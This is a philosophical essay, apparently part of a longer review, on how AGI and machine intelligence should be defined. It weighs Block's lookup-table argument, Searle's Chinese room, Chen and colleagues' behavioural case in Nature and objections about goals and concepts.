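Goldfeder and colleagues would replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence". A system has it if it can learn to outperform people at anything they can do, and can learn useful tasks that they cannot do. They measure it by how quickly the system acquires new skills. This resembles Chollet's definition, except that they do not want to use human performance as the benchmark.

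The definition still depends on people, because the system has to exceed them at every human task. Goldfeder and colleagues criticise OpenAI's charter for requiring tests on an ever-growing set of tasks, but checking whether a system can learn to beat people at anything would have the same problem. They also do not say what makes a task useful.

Speed also needs a unit. AlphaZero mastered chess in hours, but in that time it played far more games than a person could in a lifetime. It adapted faster than people if speed is measured in hours, but much more slowly if it is measured in games. The proposal can't be used to rank machines above or below people until someone chooses a unit.

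### Scoring a person on a machine's abilities

One way to check whether a human standard is fair is to reverse it. Suppose a test covers five things that language models do, with the performance of a leading model as full marks. The scores for the adult are invented but plausible:

| Ability | Full marks (20 points) | Well-educated adult |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Answering degree-level questions in every subject | 3 |
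| Languages | Writing well in 50 languages | 1 |
| Memory for text | Quoting any line of a long report after one reading | 0 |
| Speed | Summarising that report within a minute | 0 |
| Written reasoning | Solving unfamiliar logic problems | 18 |

The adult scores 22 out of 100, with a geometric mean of zero. A machine psychologist might report a jagged profile with critical deficits in memory and speed. People could score even lower if the test included abilities with no human equivalent. Burnell and colleagues note that machines can have such abilities, for example taking in text directly without seeing or hearing it.

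One could object that this list was chosen to make people look bad. CHC theory also favors people, though not by design, because it came from tests of people and so could not include an ability that every person lacks. Hendrycks and colleagues also cap each ability at 10 points, so a machine can lose points wherever it falls short of people but cannot earn extra points where it surpasses them. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics, and a model that proves new theorems can score no higher.

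A stronger objection is that people manage well without knowing 50 languages, while someone who cannot form new memories needs constant help. This is a good reason to give memory more weight than languages, but it is based on how useful memory is, and would apply even if machines had memory and people did not.

### Less intelligent or only less human

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, June 2026) audits the main kinds of AGI definition. It rates each on whether it leads to a clear test, requires breadth, takes a position on autonomy, specifies its standard of comparison and stays stable over time. It rates the CHC-based definition high on three of these criteria and partial on the other two, and the looser idea that AGI means beating people at cognitive tasks partial on one and low on four. The ratings are one person's judgement of how well the definitions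 could settle public disputes, not of whether they are true.

Aguilera Briones then applied the definitions to the claim that AI systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many tasks. The claim can hold under a definition based on task performance if the tasks are broad enough, but it fails under the CHC-based definition, which requires a system to match the adult on every ability. Both definitions use the same human for comparison, so machines rank lower because of the requirement to match people on every ability. People would fail the same requirement on a list of machine abilities.

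The audit relied on evidence from 2024 and 2025, including ARC-AGI-2 results that newer systems have far surpassed, but its conceptual points do not depend on those figures. Aguilera Briones observes that a standard of intelligence need not be human, and that human norms do not establish that a test measures the same thing in a machine.

A reasonable way to interpret a low score is to ask whether the missing ability would help almost any agent, human or not, achieve its goals in many environments. Remembering what happened and not inventing facts would both help. GPT-5 lost 14 points on these abilities, which is good evidence that it was less generally capable than a person in those respects. It lost three more on rhythm, musical judgement and handling a mouse quickly, but these weaknesses mostly made it less like a person.

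Vision is harder to classify. Blindness does not make people less intelligent, but a machine that misreads charts will fail at a lot of ordinary work. If it reasons well when given the same information in words, the problem is its vision rather than its reasoning. Results on matrix puzzles suggest that this was often true of the best models of 2025.

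## Intelligence as a matter of how the answer is produced

Under the definitions considered so far, a machine could in principle earn a high rank through its results, although Chollet's definition also counts what the machine needed in order to learn. Some philosophers and AI researchers instead think that a system is intelligent only if it produces its answers in the right way, for example by understanding the question or by pursuing goals of its own. On this view, a machine could match people on every test and still have no intelligence.

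### A machine that looks up every answer

The best-known argument for this view comes from the American philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block's target is a definition inspired by the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. According to that definition, intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types. Block argues against it in five steps:

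1. People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour, so the conversations in which one party always replies sensibly are also finite in number.
2. A large enough team of programmers could in principle write them all down.
3. A machine that stored the list could reply sensibly to anything the judge typed.
4. The machine would not be intelligent, because it would only search a list of replies that other people had thought of.
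5. The capacity to reply sensibly is therefore not enough for intelligence, which depends partly on how a system produces its replies.

When the judge types sentence A, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its next sentence, B. If the judge then types C, the machine looks for conversations that begin with A, B and C. Block says the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster".

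One possible objection to the fourth step is that programmers are responsible for whatever any machine does. Block replies that if programmers give a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, the intelligence it shows is its own. But if the table machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers had already thought of that pun. Block compares the table machine to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other.

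The computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, points out that no person needs to have thought of the table's replies. Programmers often speed up a program by calculating its answers in advance and storing them. An automatic tool could in principle turn a working computer model of a mind into a table in the same way. McDermott argues that anyone who credits the original model with thoughts should credit the table with them too. But Block's paper says that even a table formed by cosmic accident would be unintelligent, because looking up an entry is such elementary processing. Block seems to be right about the table in use. If any thinking took place, it happened while the tool was calculating the answers.

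### Whether it matters that the table could not exist

Block estimates that a table for an hour's conversation would need about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ entries. McDermott calculates about 10³⁶⁷ possible messages per turn even if the judge has to use mostly common words, and fifty turns give a number with more than 17,000 digits. The volume of the observable universe is only about 10¹⁸⁵ cubic Planck lengths, where a Planck length is the scale at which current theories of space stop being reliable.

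Block answers that a definition has to hold in every possible case, so one counterexample refutes it even if nobody could build the machine. This is a good reply to someone who defines intelligence as a capacity for sensible behaviour, but it does not work against someone who only treats such behaviour as evidence of intelligence. McDermott reports that Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot defend Turing in this way, arguing that he claimed only that a machine thinks if it passes the test in the actual world, so a table too large for the universe is no counterexample.

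Daniel Dennett suggested repairing the definition by requiring a system to reply sensibly without resources that grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block replied that Dennett concedes the main point by adding a condition on what happens inside the system.

Block's conclusion is also narrow, since it excludes one way of producing answers without requiring any particular alternative. Block imagines Martians who behave like people but process information very differently, and says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to deny that they were intelligent. The table lacks a certain "richness" of processing, which Block admits he cannot define. The argument therefore counts against a language model only if the model works much like a table.

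### How far a language model is from the table

A language model is far too small to be such a table. A model with 500 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up a terabyte, about a hundredth of the size of the text used to train Qwen3. It could not store even that text word for word, and the text contains almost none of the conversations Block's machine would need. To reply sensibly to messages nobody has sent before, a model has to use something more general than stored replies.

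Nanda and colleagues studied a small addition network that dealt with only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums, so a complete table of answers would be easy to build. The network answered the sums in its training set correctly both when it had only memorised them and after it had developed a general method. Block is therefore right that the same answers can come from different processes. But here researchers could detect the change by testing the network on sums it had not seen, as well as by looking inside it.

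The proofs of 2026 are even less like entries in Block's table. A programmer had already thought of every reply in the table, whereas nobody had found a proof that VP ≠ VNP. Even if a model pieced the proof together from known techniques, it did not look it up. *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (2025) likewise finds that models can solve problems they could not have memorised, although they fail at some tasks that are trivial for people.

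The philosopher Tim Maudlin draws the opposite lesson in a comment on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. He says language models prove that an unintelligent system can give generally good answers without being larger than the universe. But this assumes that the models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

### Searle's Chinese room

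John Searle's *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980) presents an objection that applies to every program, not just tables. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a book of rules for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions, and by following the rules he answers as well as a native speaker, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Since a computer also only follows rules for manipulating symbols, Searle concludes that running a program cannot by itself produce understanding.

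Much of the debate about Searle's argument concerns consciousness. The argument bears on intelligence only if intelligence requires understanding, as some people assume. *Large Language Models and the Turing Test* (Rapaport, 2025) notes that some people accept that language models pass the Turing test but still deny that they are intelligent, a position that Searle's argument implies.

The usual reply is that the man is only part of a system, which may understand Chinese even if he does not. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do everything in his head and still not understand Chinese. Block's view is less sweeping than Searle's, since he holds that some systems that manipulate symbols are intelligent.

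Suppose someone passes a new matrix puzzle, described in Chinese, into Searle's room, and the right answer comes out. The man inside doesn't know that he has solved a puzzle, and whoever wrote his rules had never seen this one. The room has still solved a new problem, which is what most AI writers mean by fluid intelligence. Searle's argument can show at most that the room did so without understanding. It therefore doesn't undermine definitions based on solving problems, but if intelligence means understanding in Searle's sense, no test score can refute it.

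### The case for inferring intelligence from behaviour

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) defend the opposite view in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature*. They argue that people infer one another's intelligence from conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside each other's heads to check for understanding. No single test is decisive, but the evidence accumulates. They think machines should be judged the same way, and that current language models easily meet that standard.

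They start from a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can do. A system needs breadth across subjects and real competence within them, but it does not need to be perfect or to master every field, since no person does. Nor does it have to work as a human brain does. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes three tiers of evidence in the article:

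| Tier | Evidence | Language models in early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Basic literacy and adequate conversation | Reached |
| Expert | Olympiad gold medals, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning | Reached |
| Superhuman | Revolutionary scientific discoveries | Not needed, since few people reach it |

Johnson cites a 2025 study as an example of the lowest tier. Judges in that study took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the actual people. The proofs of November 2026 are a reasonable candidate for the highest tier.

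Chen and colleagues also argue that several supposed requirements for intelligence, such as having a body, are not essential. They cite Stephen Hawking, who interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. But Hawking grew up with an able body, so his example shows only that intelligence can survive the loss of movement. Their other example, an alien that communicates by radio, is better because most people would call it intelligent without asking about its body.

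They argue that learning inefficiently doesn't make models less intelligent, since a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level plays as well as one who took a single year. The two players are equally skilled, but the faster learner is more intelligent by Chollet's definition. They assume that Chollet is wrong without giving a reason.

Maudlin objects that Block's lookup table could do everything that Chen and colleagues' definition of intelligence requires. This is a fair criticism of the definition, but Chen and colleagues don't need the definition. They can treat success on many tasks as evidence of intelligence rather than as what intelligence is, and no model is anything like the table.

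### Whether people and models are comparable black boxes

In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Alfredo Vannacci (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues treat people and language models as black boxes and compare their outputs. He argues that nobody fully understands how human minds work, so intelligence is the only available explanation for what people do. Language models, by contrast, were built by engineers who know that they work by statistically optimised prediction of the next token. Vannacci thinks this mechanism explains a model's behaviour without intelligence. In his view, to establish that a machine had general intelligence, someone would have to show that its known mechanism could not fully account for what it did.

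This standard is too strict. A complete account of a person's neurons might one day explain everything that person says, but it would be strange to conclude from this that the person had never been intelligent. Describing a system's mechanism can explain how the system is intelligent rather than show that it is not.

Vannacci also overstates what engineers know. A model learns to predict the next token in pretraining, but this does not explain how the trained network solves a particular problem. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the *Nature* article, told Johnson that researchers have built very capable systems without understanding why they succeeded. The blogger kripken (2026) reports that respected academics disagree even about how well they understand language models, though many think their understanding is very limited.

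Maudlin defends the asymmetry better. He argues that an inference from behaviour should use all the available evidence, including how the system came about. A shopper can normally recognise fruit at a glance, but should look more carefully after learning that someone has been making convincing imitations. An exam result is weaker evidence of reasoning in a model that may have trained on the questions than in a student who has never seen them. This is a reason to demand better tests of models than of people, but not to ignore a model's success on a problem that nobody had solved.

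### Whether models grasp concepts

Another reply is that intelligence requires a grasp of concepts, which correct answers do not guarantee. In *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus describe a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without. The pigeons could also sort pictures they had never seen, but this did not show that they could reason flexibly about people.

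Quattrociocchi and colleagues also describe a study in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources. Their classifications often agreed, but people tended to withhold judgement when the evidence was thin, while models gave confident verdicts. The researchers conclude that the models were replacing judgement with what sounded plausible.

The study is good evidence that agreement on a few answers can hide important differences. But unwarranted confidence is also behaviour, and a broader test would measure it. The pigeons, too, would have revealed their limits if someone had given them other tasks involving people. Both examples are reasons to test a concept in many ways, as Mitchell's group did when it found that models sometimes solved puzzles by following unintended rules. Neither example shows that behaviour is useless as evidence about concepts.

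A commenter on *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, says that models could draw a possum and label its body parts, but might put the label "ear" on a foot. The commenter blames a lack of experience of the world outside text. Another commenter replies that developers often trained the image and language parts separately and joined them later. For such models, the drawing would be poor evidence of what the language part had learned. Asking the model in words where a possum's ears are would help separate the two explanations.

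Quattrociocchi and colleagues also accuse Chen and colleagues of weakening the original meaning of AGI, and cite Legg and Hutter's definition as an example of the older standard. That definition gives little support to an argument about underlying processes, because it measures only how much reward an agent obtains, not how the agent obtains it. Quattrociocchi and colleagues attribute AI's mathematical results mainly to rapid recombination of known techniques. They note that some of the problems had stayed open because they were obscure, but VP ≠ VNP was not obscure.

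### Whether "human-level" describes one thing

The blog post *Turing cycles* objects to the question of whether AI has human-level intelligence, because such intelligence is a mix of related abilities and AI may have it in one sense but not in another. This resembles the objection to a single scale of intelligence.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that general intelligence has no exact threshold, but say that people can recognise clear cases without one. For example, a person clearly has general intelligence and a pocket calculator clearly does not. This answers a worry about vagueness, but *Turing cycles* raises the separate objection that a model can be clearly above the human level in one ability and clearly below it in another. This objection weakens the headline claim that AI has reached human level and, equally, the claim that AI as a whole has not.

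### Goals of one's own

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, favours John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton argued that language models lack goals in the relevant sense, because predicting the next word does not change anything in the world. In *On the construction of artificial general intelligence*, Prudkov (2025) also treats intelligence as a characteristic of goal-directed agents and judges existing designs insufficient for AGI.

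Sutton's objection fits a model that has only been pretrained. It fits less well once developers train the model to complete tasks with reinforcement learning and give it tools to act with. When GPT-6 Astra plays an unfamiliar game, it has to find out what counts as winning and then choose moves that lead to a win, which is pursuing a goal in the ordinary sense. If this is enough, the definition includes current agents, and they rank below people only where they are worse at achieving goals.

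A stricter version requires the goals to be the system's own. One commenter on Leiter Reports argues that a calculator's goals belong to its user, and that a more versatile tool is still a tool. In a new situation nobody has specified what to do, so a general intelligence must decide for itself what is worth doing. Chen and colleagues admit that language models do not form independent goals, but compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when someone asked. The commenter replies that people believed the oracle had purposes and that it chose to wait.

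Another participant in the discussion cites research in which models plan ahead and set their own subgoals, and adds that companies have safety reasons not to build models that choose their own goals. Subgoals do not meet the strict requirement, because they serve a goal someone else supplied. Under that requirement, current models rank below people even if they achieve every goal they are given.

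But the requirement is hard to defend as a condition of intelligence. A chemist who spends a career on problems set by an employer is no less intelligent for it. The chemist also has private goals, but the ability to solve the chemical problems does not come from them. It is also unclear what makes a goal one's own, since people get many of their goals from evolution and upbringing. *Narrow and general intelligence* (Markose, Prescott and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the editors of a research collection trace the scope of human intelligence to the need to keep the body in a stable condition. That need may explain why intelligence evolved, but bacteria also regulate their internal state, so having it does not make an organism intelligent. Choosing goals well is a valuable ability that current models mostly lack or that developers discourage. It seems better to count it as one ability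 among others than as a condition for having any intelligence.

### What evidence could change the verdict

Definitions of this kind can place machines below people whatever their scores, because they add a condition that a score alone cannot establish. They also do not rank systems as an IQ test does. Block uses "intelligence" for the possession of thought or reason, and explicitly distinguishes this from the sense in which one person is more intelligent than another. Under such a definition, a machine that fails the condition has no intelligence, so it ranks below even the person with the lowest test score.

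Evidence can still bear on some of these conditions. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* uses a framework from the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. Block's condition is about the procedure, while test scores mostly measure whether the system solves the problem. Researchers can study procedures by changing something inside a model and checking whether its answers change as expected, as they did with Othello-GPT's record of the board. If such experiments showed that a model's reasoning consisted mostly of retrieving stored answers, its scores would be much weaker evidence of intelligence. So far, researchers have found some general procedures, mostly in small models.

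Researchers can also partly test whether a system has goals. They can block its usual route to a result and see whether it finds another, or interrupt it and see whether it returns to the task. Whether those goals are its own depends on what "its own" means, which critics would first have to define.

Searle's condition differs because his argument applies to any program, however it works inside, so neither a better score nor a discovery about a model's procedures could satisfy it. Someone who accepts the argument can consistently deny that running a program is ever enough to make a computer intelligent, but they can't predict from this which problems the computer will fail to solve.
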